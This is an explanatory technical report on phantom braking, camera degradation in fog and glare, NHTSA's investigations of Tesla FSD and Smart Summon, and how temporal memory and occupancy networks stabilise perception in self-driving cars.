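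NHTSA closed the case because complaints had fallen and the braking had shown little danger. It found no collisions and judged that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause one. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If the driver behind brakes in the same way after a short delay, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. If a car loses 20 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres, which is 0.45 seconds of following distance at 67 mph. Most drivers leave more than that, though a tailgater may not, and a driver who reacts more slowly or brakes less hard needs more room.

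The finding is reasonable evidence that this kind of braking rarely caused crashes in these cars. NHTSA did not conclude that the cars were free of defects, and it expressly reserves the right to take further action.

### Missy Cummings's argument about the whole industry

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, considers phantom braking a much more serious problem. In her IEEE Spectrum essay, she argues that any carmaker using computer vision and AI is susceptible to it. The networks in these cars compare a scene statistically with the labelled images they were trained on, without understanding the context as a person would. A shadow that resembles an obstacle can therefore make a car brake, and the same car may behave differently on the same road when the sun has moved. Developers cannot predict all the failures because they cannot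 collect images of every possible scene.

Cummings supports this with reports of phantom braking from many manufacturers, in both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems. These reports are good evidence that the problem is not limited to Tesla, but weaker evidence for her explanation, since she calls the cause "still a mystery".

Her later study looked at more than 200 crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California between December 2021 and November 2023. The results appear in Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025):

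| Finding | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind | Nearly half |
| The car detected an object that did not exist | About half |
| Another road user did something unexpected | Nearly a third |
| The car failed to detect an object | 10% |

These companies' cars appear to have braked for nothing far more often than they missed things, at least among the incidents that ended in a crash. The decision rule would predict this for cars with no driver to catch a miss. Their makers have good reason to let them brake on weaker evidence, and other drivers then bear some of the harm when they run into them.

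Cummings puts the rear-end figure at about twice the rate for human drivers, but it is a share of crashes, not a rate per mile, so it could double without any extra phantom braking. Suppose one in four of a human driver's crashes is a collision from behind. If a driverless car has just as many of these per mile but avoids two-thirds of the other kinds, half of its crashes will be collisions from behind. The share was even higher in earlier California records, where other vehicles had struck automated cars from behind in 73% of crashes in autonomous mode (Goodall, 2021).

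It is also hard to tell from a crash report why a car braked. Cummings drew much of her data from reports that companies had to file with NHTSA. A car that stops suddenly may have detected an object that was not there, or it may have misjudged a real one. Her essay describes a Cruise taxi that misjudged a real oncoming car in June 2022. The taxi turned left across traffic, wrongly predicted that the other car would turn, and stopped in the middle of the junction, where the other car hit it.

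The study also cannot isolate cameras as the source of the problem, because Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar too. Extra sensors help only if the software uses them well. In March 2023 a Cruise car drove into the back of an articulated bus, although the car's lidar had correctly detected the bus. The software rejected the lidar data and instead used a model that estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus.

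Cummings also compared overall crash rates. Human drivers had 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than interstates, and drivers for services such as Uber had nearly 1,400. Waymo had about 1,000, Cruise as many as 3,000, and Zoox as many as 4,000. The driverless companies had covered too few miles for these differences to be statistically significant, so Cummings moved on to the causes of the crashes.

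Newer evidence on Waymo is much more favourable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that its cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, which makes the comparison fairer because people leave many minor collisions unreported. The result weakens any claim that phantom braking makes driverless cars more dangerous overall, but phantom braking could still cause some crashes even if Waymo's cars prevent many others.

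Cummings's concern and NHTSA's finding of low hazard can both be right, because they concern different kinds of braking. The Teslas in PE22002 slowed but did not stop on fast roads, and their drivers could override the braking with the accelerator. A driverless car may stop completely and has nobody inside to override the braking. Under the same assumptions as before, a car that stops from 25 mph closes the gap to the vehicle behind by about 17 metres, which uses up 1.5 seconds of following distance instead of 0.45. Many city drivers leave less than 1.5 seconds. When Land Line published its account in March 2025, NHTSA was investigating Zoox over sudden braking that had led to rear-end collisions.

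Cummings worries most about driverless lorries. The crashes in her study happened at fairly low speeds and did little damage, but a heavy lorry that brakes hard on a motorway could jackknife. NHTSA's finding is little reassurance about such lorries, because it is based on cars that slowed briefly, stayed in their lanes and had a driver ready to accelerate.

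## What happens when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras

Flicker comes from disturbances that affect one frame but not the next. Low sun, fog and airborne dust can degrade every frame for several seconds, so a detector may miss a lorry throughout instead of detecting it intermittently. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes in which Teslas had FSD engaged in such conditions. The agency is examining whether the software could detect that its camera images were degraded, and whether it warned the driver in time.

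### How poor visibility lowers detection scores

Detectors rely on edges and textures, which are differences in brightness. Contrast is this difference divided by the background's brightness, so a lorry half as bright as the sky behind it has a contrast of 50%.

Fog droplets scatter the lorry's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it. Contrast therefore falls with distance:

C = C₀ × e^(−βd)

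C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance and β measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which a black object's contrast falls to 5%, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. The table assumes a lorry with a close-up contrast of 50% and a detector that needs at least an invented threshold of 10%.

| Visibility | Distance at which the detector finds the lorry | Highest speed from which the car can stop, braking at 4 m/s² |
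|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 215 m | 93 mph |
| 200 m | 107 m | 66 mph |
| 100 m | 54 m | 46 mph |
| 50 m | 27 m | 33 mph |

At 67 mph, a car braking hard, at 10 metres per second squared, takes 45 metres to stop. If visibility is 100 metres, that leaves about 1.8 seconds to detect a stationary obstacle and start braking. Dust reduces contrast much as fog does, but a car can enter a thick cloud of it with little warning.

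Glare reduces contrast by adding light. Suppose one camera pixel collects 10,000 photons from the sky and another collects 8,000 from a lorry seen against it, a contrast of 20%. If sunlight scattered inside the lens adds 90,000 photons to each, the totals become 100,000 and 98,000, and the contrast falls to 2%. A sensor that saturates at 60,000 photons per pixel records the same value for both, so the lorry can't be distinguished from the sky. A shorter exposure prevents saturation but collects less light from shaded parts of the road.

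A detector might give a lorry confidence scores between 0.85 and 0.92 in clear air, but between 0.30 and 0.38 in fog. With a threshold of 0.5, it would miss the lorry in every foggy frame.

### Why memory cannot bridge a long gap

In thick fog, the tracker may never confirm a new object. If the detector has a 20% chance of finding a lorry in each frame, three detections in a row take 155 frames on average. At 36 frames a second, that is 4.3 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 129 metres. Because fog affects every frame alike, the real wait can be much longer.

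If the car saw an object before visibility worsened, it can track the object better, but only for a short time. Suppose the car follows another vehicle into a dust cloud 150 metres long, which takes five seconds to cross at 30 metres per second. A tracker that coasts, or predicts the vehicle's position without new detections, for 0.4 seconds deletes the track after 12 metres. If it coasts for all five seconds and the other vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the predicted position ends up 50 metres too far ahead.

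Memory is more reliable for a stopped lorry, because its position doesn't change. But memory only helps if the car detected the lorry before entering the dust.

### Recognising that the cameras cannot see

When the system can no longer rely on its memory of the scene, it needs to detect that its view is poor so that it can slow down or warn the driver. NHTSA calls the software that does this a degradation detection system.

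Such software has to recognise several different problems. Dirt on a camera stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves, so software can look for patches that never change. In fog, the nearby road may look normal while distant objects fade. Condensation can also blur a camera from the inside. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that it forms between the lens and outer cover of some Tesla cameras and that FSD sometimes fails to detect it, but gives no figures.

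The warning also has to come early. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 139 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, so the warning must come at least 4.6 seconds before the car would reach the lorry. In 100-metre visibility, the detector in the table finds the lorry only 1.8 seconds before the car would reach it. The system must therefore warn about the fog before it detects any obstacle. The driver may not see far through the fog either, so slowing the car would also help. In glare, a driver who lowers the sun visor may see much better than the camera.

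Detection scores are a poor guide to how well the cameras can see. An empty road and a road hidden by fog can both produce no detections. Suppose one stretch of road in 10,000 contains a stopped lorry, and the detector finds 99% of these lorries in clear air but only 20% in fog. When it detects nothing, the chance that a lorry is there is about 1 in a million in clear air and 1 in 12,500 in fog, which is 80 times as high. Software that ignores the fog will treat both results as equally strong evidence that the road is clear.

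A network that scores the open road directly has a similar weakness. Its developers may have adjusted its scores so that "clear road" at 0.95 is right 95% of the time on their recordings. If those recordings contain little dust, the network can still give 0.95 in a dust cloud and be wrong far more than 5% of the time. Ordinary training does not teach a network to lower its scores for images unlike its training images.

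Developers can train a separate network to recognise degraded images, but they need examples of each condition and must choose a threshold for issuing warnings. Lowering the threshold produces earlier warnings, but drivers may start to ignore them if harmless haze triggers too many.

### NHTSA's investigation of FSD

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002.

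| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Cars covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |

The casualty figures come from the agency's tables. The 2026 table lists two "injury incidents" but only one injury, with no explanation for the difference.

In 2024 NHTSA described the alleged defect in FSD as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026 the agency was describing it as a failure to detect when its cameras are degraded and warn the driver, though it is still examining how well FSD detects other road users.

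NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, says that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD gave no warning of poor camera performance until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The agency does not say how many, or which failure occurred in which crash. Longer memory might have helped a car that lost track of the vehicle ahead, but a car that never detected it needed a better sensor, better recognition or a lower speed.

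Tesla built its degradation detection in mid-2021, as it began to give up radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal crash from November 2023. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, but NHTSA does not draw that conclusion. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it, and Tesla made no such claim about the other six. In its opening summary for the engineering analysis, NHTSA wrote that the evidence raises concerns about the system both as Tesla first released it and after the update. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

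Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is not enough information to judge how dangerous FSD is in fog. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. It is also unclear how far these cars drove in poor visibility. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather, so even a full answer would not be enough to calculate a crash rate for fog or glare.

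Outsiders can check little of this because Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its incident data confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight. Tesla argued in the later letter that disclosure would reveal how its software works and how it investigates incidents. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that another Tesla response has no public version.

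### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, asks for much of the missing evidence.

One of NHTSA's requests concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla supplied during the first stage of the investigation. NHTSA considers it relevant to design changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and asked for the related test records, technical reports and internal messages. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the contents are not public. The document could also describe older cars, a narrow set of tests or a proposal that Tesla rejected for good reasons.

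NHTSA also asked Tesla which cars have "direct photon-counting", what tests it ran and whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described the feature as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of an image processed for human viewing. This could help, because processing can discard small differences in brightness. In the glare example, the lorry and the sky still differ by 2,000 photons, while the random variation in a count of 100,000 is only about 316, so a network with access to those counts could still find the lorry. But if the sensor has reached its limit of 60,000, the difference is lost before any software receives the data.

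In its reply to the letter, Tesla must also state how far away FSD can detect an object, how far away it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla must give these figures for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, or explain how it expects performance to differ. Real detection distances would replace the invented 10% contrast limit in the fog table and show the highest speed at which FSD can stop before reaching an object it has detected.

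In its letter, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. For each of two pieces of software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it requests the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust, the threshold, and counts of correct and false alarms.

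NHTSA is also asking why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla may have wanted to annoy drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen is more likely to miss a silent alert. In another request, the agency asks whether changes meant to reduce phantom braking in poor visibility made FSD miss more real hazards.

For each crash, the agency asked for video, vehicle logs, the planned path and a simulated recreation of what the in-car display would have shown. Comparing these could show whether FSD never detected a lorry, detected it and then lost it, or tracked it without braking, which the display alone could not show.

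The driver is supposed to compensate for these failures, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's publicity makes drivers less likely to do so. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, questioned Tesla about a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". The July letter lists that statement among 15 examples of such publicity. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which gives a driver who believes it less reason to take over when the road is no longer visible.

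Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the individual crashes. By early December 2026 there was no public record of the answers, a recall or a decision to close the case. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

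### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Elon Musk argues that adding radar to cameras can make the combined picture worse. In messages to Electrek's editor, he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. The editor pointed him to existing products, but Musk did not reply on that point. Electrek says these radars are now widely available, and that Tesla's engineers reportedly warned Musk against removing radar.

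Musk's argument is sound if the software relies on the wrong sensor. Suppose a camera measures distance with a typical error of 2 metres in clear air and 10 metres in fog, while a radar's error is 6 metres in both. The table shows the typical error when the software averages the two measurements using various weights, assuming their errors are independent.

| | Camera alone | Equal weights | Weights set for clear air | Weights set for the actual conditions |
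|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 2.0 m | 3.2 m | 1.9 m | 1.9 m |
| Fog | 10.0 m | 5.8 m | 9.0 m | 5.1 m |

In clear air, giving the radar as much weight as the camera makes the result worse, as Musk says. With the right weights, the radar adds almost nothing in clear air but halves the error in fog. To choose those weights, the software must detect when the camera is degraded. A car with several sensors therefore needs degradation detection too, though it can get a useful clue when the radar detects a vehicle that the camera does not.

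Critics argue that different sensors fail in different conditions. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says radar would detect obstacles beyond the range of sight. Physics supports this for fog, because car radar commonly uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, which pass through with little scattering. Sun glare does not affect radar either. Lidar helps less in fog, because its wavelength is much shorter and the droplets scatter it much as they scatter visible light, but it is more useful in darkness.

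Radar has its own weakness with stationary objects. A radar with an angular resolution of 4 degrees can separate two objects 100 metres away only if they are at least 7 metres apart, about the width of two lanes. It may not be able to tell a stopped lorry from a roadside sign, and software that ignores reflections from signs to avoid false braking may ignore the lorry too. A resolution of 1 degree reduces the 7 metres to 1.7.

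The crash record gives some support to Tesla's camera-only approach. The Teslas in Williston and Culver City had radar and still hit a lorry and a fire engine, and a Cruise car hit a bus that its lidar had correctly detected. More sensors do not guarantee a better response, but the software in all three cars made poor use of their sensors. Tesla also runs driverless taxis in Texas without radar or lidar, which is good evidence that cameras can be enough in some conditions. It is weaker evidence about fog and dust, because a taxi operator can suspend service when visibility is poor.

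The critics' best recent evidence is the NHTSA file and Musk's concession about high-resolution radar. The file documents crashes in the conditions where radar should help most, but does not show that radar would have prevented them. Waymo's low crash rate is encouraging for cars with several kinds of sensor, but Waymo also differs from Tesla in software, maps and choice of roads. A fair test would be to drive the same car towards the same obstacle in fog, glare and dust, with and without radar. NHTSA may run a similar test, since Electrek reports that an engineering analysis involves technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers.

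## How video memory and occupancy networks steady perception

A tracker receives only the boxes that pass the detector's threshold, so if a lorry scores just below it, the tracker gets the same input as it would from an empty road. Temporal fusion keeps this weaker evidence by using features, the numbers a network computes from an image before it identifies objects. The network combines features from past frames with those from the present frame.

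Suppose the odds of a lorry at some spot on the road start at 1 to 10, and each frame doubles them. A single frame raises the odds to 1 to 5, a probability of 17%, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports nothing. Five frames together multiply the starting odds by 32, to 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. Real frames share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller in practice. But a network that pools evidence before applying a threshold can still find objects that a single-frame detector would never pass to a tracker.

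### Building a memory in a top-down grid

Many camera-based systems pool this evidence in a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid around the car. An object stays the same size in the grid as the car approaches, so frames are easier to combine there than as raw images. *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential version. Its grid has 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre across, and reaches 51 metres ahead, behind and to each side.

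To fill the grid, the software takes four points at different heights above each cell's position on the map. It calculates where each point would appear in the camera images and collects the image features around it. Cells along the same line of sight receive similar features, so the network has to learn which of them contains the lorry.

The software then shifts the grid it stored for the previous frame to account for the car's measured movement and rotation. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, with half a second between frames. A stopped lorry that was 40 metres ahead is now 30 metres ahead, so without this shift its stored features would be about 20 cells too far forward.

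Finally, the network combines the shifted grid with the new camera features, using weights it learned in training. The result becomes the stored grid for the next frame, so the memory stays the same size however long the car drives.

Li and colleagues also trained a version without the memory. On the nuScenes recordings, the memory roughly halved the average error in estimated speed, from 0.80 to 0.39 metres per second. For objects that were less than 40% visible, it raised the share detected by more than 6 percentage points. Partial occlusion is a common cause of flicker, so the memory may also reduce flicker, but the researchers scored each frame separately and did not measure this directly.

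### Remembering objects instead of places

Shifting the grid corrects for the car's own motion but not for that of other road users. A vehicle crossing at 15 metres per second moves about 15 cells in half a second, so its old features are far from its new position. BEVFormer can search nearby cells for those features, but only within a limited area. The problem is smaller at a Tesla's 36 frames a second because the same vehicle moves less than one cell between frames.

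*Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed storing a short list of objects instead. Its network, StreamPETR, keeps the 256 highest-scoring candidates from each of the last four frames. For each candidate, it stores a learned description, a position, a velocity, the time and the car's position. When a new frame arrives, the network adjusts these entries for the elapsed time and the motion of both the object and the car, then compares them with the candidates in the new frame. Its memory holds 1,024 entries, compared with 40,000 cells in BEVFormer's grid.

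The table compares the two designs on the nuScenes test recordings, using the same type of image-processing network.

| | mAP | Overall nuScenes score | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer without memory | 43.5% | 49.5% | 0.84 m/s |
| BEVFormer | 48.1% | 56.9% | 0.38 m/s |
| StreamPETR | 55.0% | 63.6% | 0.24 m/s |

The first two rows show the effect of memory alone. StreamPETR differs from BEVFormer in other ways too, so its lead does not prove that a list is better than a grid. With a larger image network, StreamPETR scored 67.6% overall, about level with CenterPoint, a detector that uses lidar. Later designs have overtaken both systems.

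A list of objects takes little memory and computation because it leaves out most of the scene. If the network never proposes a fallen ladder as a possible object, the ladder won't be on the list. A grid stores features for every cell, whether or not the network can classify what is there.

### Tesla's two queues

Tesla described its video memory at its AI Day in August 2021. Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI team, said the network stored features in two queues, adding an entry to one about every 27 milliseconds and to the other after every metre the car travelled.

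The time-based queue helps when passing traffic briefly hides a vehicle. It is less useful at a red light, where a one-minute wait produces more than 2,000 nearly identical frames. By then, a queue covering a few seconds would have lost the lane arrows the car passed 30 metres back. The distance-based queue still holds them, because it adds nothing while the car is stationary. But it would also miss a cyclist who pulled up beside the waiting car, so the network needs both queues.

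Karpathy showed clips in which the video network kept tracking vehicles through brief occlusions that disrupted the single-frame version. Tesla did not publish measurements of how much the queues reduced flicker across its fleet.

### Why an occupancy network needs no name for an obstacle

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small blocks, called voxels, and predicts which of them are filled. Suppose the network assigns these probabilities to a voxel that contains part of an overturned lorry:

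| Lorry | Trailer | Wall | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

No label reaches 0.5, so a detector with that threshold would report nothing. But the probability that something fills the voxel is 0.75, which is enough reason not to drive through it.

The training data also helps, because researchers usually build the labels from lidar recordings, which show that a surface is present even if nobody has named the object. A camera-only network can learn from these labels and then run in a car without lidar. It still has to infer distance from images, though, and it can miss a shape or surface unlike anything in its training data.

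The network that Elluswamy presented in 2022 followed this approach. It combined images from all the cameras and from several past moments into one three-dimensional volume, then predicted which parts were occupied and how they were moving. The motion estimate matters because a planner can wait for a moving obstacle to clear the lane but must steer around a wall.

Small objects are still difficult. Occ3D, a public benchmark, uses voxels 0.4 metres across. The arm of a car-park barrier may be 10 centimetres thick, so it fills only a small part of each voxel it passes through.

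### Occupancy networks flicker too

An occupancy network still has to classify each voxel as filled or empty, and that classification can change from frame to frame. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes these changes to sensor noise, occlusion, thresholds and the limits of the networks. In one example, roadside plants repeatedly hide part of a pedestrian. SurroundOcc, which processes each frame separately, misses the pedestrian in two of five frames, and BEVDet4D-Occ, which has a memory, still misses the pedestrian in one.

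The researchers built an add-on called OccLinker, which leaves the original network unchanged. It takes stored features from one or more earlier frames, along with the differences between camera images taken about 0.1 seconds apart. From these it learns a correction, which it adds to the network's raw scores before they become probabilities:

corrected probabilities = softmax(original scores + correction)

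Softmax is the standard function that turns raw scores into probabilities. If a voxel scores 1.0 for "pedestrian" and 1.4 for "empty", and no other label matters, the probability of a pedestrian is 40%. Adding 0.6 to the pedestrian score raises that probability to 55%, so the pedestrian stays in the output.

To measure flicker, Yu and colleagues count the voxels whose label changes between consecutive frames:

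consistency = 1 − average share of voxels that change label

They calculate this separately for moving and static objects and give the result out of 100. Adding OccLinker to SurroundOcc raised the score for moving objects by 2.31 points, to 60.64. Adding it to a network called ViewFormer raised the score by 2.87 points, to 70.13. With ViewFormer, OccLinker used 105 MB of extra memory and 0.01 seconds per frame on a data-centre graphics card. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in that time.

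The scores for moving objects look low partly because the measure counts real changes as instability. If a car drives forward by its own length between frames, every voxel it occupied changes label, just as if the network had lost the car. Even a perfect network would score below 100. As with Tung and colleagues' measure, a network can score 100 by repeating the same wrong labels from frame to frame.

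Yu and colleagues demonstrate this weakness by testing a simple running average, which mixes each new prediction with the old ones. The table shows the results with SurroundOcc. Accuracy is the overlap between predicted and true voxels, averaged over all classes. The researchers recalculated the first row for this test, so it differs slightly from the baseline used to calculate the 2.31-point gain.

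| | Accuracy | Consistency, moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 20.26 | 58.06 |
| Heavy smoothing | 11.84 | 89.16 |
| Lighter smoothing, corrected for the car's motion | 20.13 | 61.66 |
| OccLinker | 20.67 | 60.64 |

Heavy smoothing produces a very steady picture that is often wrong. The running average in the third row competes better with OccLinker. It needs no training, and it gave slightly better consistency and nearly the same accuracy. OccLinker has the advantage of improving both consistency and accuracy, although its accuracy for moving objects alone fell slightly with SurroundOcc, from 18.39 to 18.26.

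Memory did not guarantee stability in these tests. BEVFormer, adapted to predict occupancy, scored 52.84 for moving objects, below the 58.33 of SurroundOcc, which has no memory. The networks differ in other ways, so this does not show that memory caused the flicker. Yu and colleagues suggest that combining many past features can introduce irrelevant or noisy ones. They tested only on benchmarks derived from nuScenes and warn that sudden changes in light, such as at the mouth of a tunnel, can disrupt the image differences OccLinker uses.

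### Smart Summon as a field test

Tesla installed an upgraded occupancy network during an NHTSA investigation of "Actually Smart Summon", which lets a user move a car through a car park with a phone app. NHTSA opened the investigation on 6 January 2025, covering about 2.6 million cars. The agency was concerned that users might not have enough time to react, according to its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025).

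NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026. Its closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), reports 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards. Gates and bollards are thin or low, and a detector trained mainly on road users might have no category for them.

In one incident, a car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit. On 6 February 2025, Tesla released an update that used what NHTSA calls a "high-fidelity occupancy determination network" to improve the response to moving gates. On 20 November, Tesla added object detections from a separate neural network. This suggests the occupancy network had not solved the problem by itself, and that Tesla found it useful to identify objects as well as occupied space.

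Four earlier updates dealt with blocked cameras. In two crashes, snow had covered some or all of the forward cameras, and Summon did not detect the blockage before the car hit a parked vehicle. Better occupancy prediction would have done little to help with a covered camera.

NHTSA does not publish incident rates before and after each update, so it is impossible to tell from the file how much the occupancy network helped. NHTSA reports "millions" of Summon sessions. If there were at least two million, the 159 incidents mean at most one reported incident per roughly 12,600 sessions. The true rate may be higher, because owners probably don't report every scrape. When the investigation opened, Tesla had not reported any Summon crashes under the federal crash-reporting order, according to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*.

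Most incidents happened early in a session. NHTSA notes that users lacked a complete view around the car in the app. Another possible reason is that a car that has just come out of sleep mode has no recent video in memory, so it cannot account for a low bollard hidden below the cameras' view. The agency does not discuss this possibility or say whether the software detected the obstacles and then lost them or never detected them. It closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but stated that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

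### What a detection means in an end-to-end network

With FSD version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with a network that maps camera video to driving commands. Version 14.1.4 later added navigation and routing to the network, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025).

FSD version 15 began reaching customers on 21 November 2026. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) quotes release notes that describe an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". Tesla trained a new vision encoder, the part that turns images into features, on millions of internet videos. By 3 December, Tesla was releasing version 15.0.2, with software fixes and no new features listed, according to *特斯拉FSDv15.0.2开启推送，Model Y长续航首批更新* (IT之家, 2026).

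In a conventional system, a detection is a box that passes a threshold and goes to the planner. In an end-to-end network, the evidence for a lorry can remain spread across thousands of internal numbers until the network produces a driving command. Training adjusts those numbers to produce good driving, whether or not any of them stands for "lorry", and any list of vehicles is a separate output.

An end-to-end design could reduce the harm from flicker. A conventional planner suddenly receives a lorry when the lorry's detection score crosses the threshold, whereas an end-to-end network can respond to the same small change by braking slightly harder. But nothing guarantees a smooth response, as the one-pixel shift tests showed. Without one, flicker would make the requested braking jump, even if the list of vehicles stayed the same.

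It also becomes harder to say when the car detected an object. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect an object. Tesla could give the distance at which the lorry enters the list or the distance at which it starts to affect the car's speed, and the two may differ.

Tesla says the new encoder improved the rate of critical interventions, when a driver has to step in, by 25 times, but as Nedelea points out, it has not disclosed the starting rate. Even a well-documented drop in critical interventions would not show whether detections had become steadier, because drivers also intervene over bad planning, wrong lanes and missed signs. Training on so much video gives some reason to expect steadier features from the encoder. DINOv2, also trained on a huge image collection, was steadier than an older network in the shift tests.

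### How a stored picture goes wrong

Every system that shifts old features depends on an accurate estimate of the car's motion. A one-degree error in the car's estimated rotation moves a lorry 50 metres away sideways by 0.9 metres in the stored grid, or nearly two of BEVFormer's cells. Wheel slip can cause a similar error in the estimated distance travelled. The old and new features no longer line up, and the network may blur the lorry or place it partly in the next lane. OccLinker avoids this dependence by learning to match old and new features without the car's position, but Yu and colleagues say that its image differences may become unreliable when the car moves a long way between frames.

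Old features can also outlast the object that produced them. Suppose a network keeps 90% of its stored evidence at each frame and takes 10% from the new image. After a car drives away, its trace falls below half its original strength in 7 frames, or 0.19 seconds at 36 frames a second, and below 5% in 0.8 seconds. As with coasting, keeping less of the old evidence would clear the trace faster but would also lose a briefly hidden cyclist sooner. A learned memory can do better than a fixed percentage by retaining more where something blocks the view, but only if its training includes enough such cases.

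Training also limits how far back a memory is useful. Li and colleagues trained BEVFormer on samples from the past two seconds, so it was never directly trained to retain anything older. OccLinker was most accurate with one stored frame, from half a second earlier, and most consistent with two. With three, both accuracy and consistency fell, and with four, training needed more memory than the researchers' graphics cards had. These stored frames and features are suited to flicker and brief partial occlusion, but a child who walks behind a parked van may stay fully hidden for longer than the system retains them.

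## Keeping track of road users that cannot be seen

In psychology, object permanence means knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight. A driving system has object permanence if it keeps a previously seen object in its representation of the road while no sensor can detect that object. Coasting does this for a few frames, but a parked van can hide a pedestrian for several seconds.

Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSight*, define object permanence as a condition that must hold for every object at every time t:

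if oₜ = 0, and oₛ = 1 at some earlier time s, then Rₜ contains an entry for the object

Here o is 1 if the object returns at least one lidar or radar signal and 0 otherwise, and R is the set of objects the system is keeping track of. In words, the system must keep an entry for every object it has sensed but can no longer sense.

The condition does not cover a child who was already behind the van when the car arrived, because the system never sensed that child. It also doesn't specify how accurate the entry's position must be or when the system may delete the entry. A system that never deleted anything would meet the condition, but its world model would soon fill with objects that had left.

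### Why standard scoring discourages memory

Papais and colleagues calculate that about 30% of the objects in the nuScenes driving recordings are unobservable at any given moment. Standard practice is to ignore these objects. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) confirms that the official nuScenes scoring still excludes labelled objects with no lidar or radar return. Developers usually remove the same labels before training.

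Removing the labels trains a network to drop road users once they are hidden. Suppose a pedestrian has just walked behind a van, and the network still gives that spot a score of 0.6 for "pedestrian". Without the label, the training software treats the spot as empty. Under the logarithmic penalty common in training, the penalty is 0.92 for a score of 0.6 and 0.05 for a score of 0.05. The network therefore learns to lower its score as soon as the pedestrian disappears.

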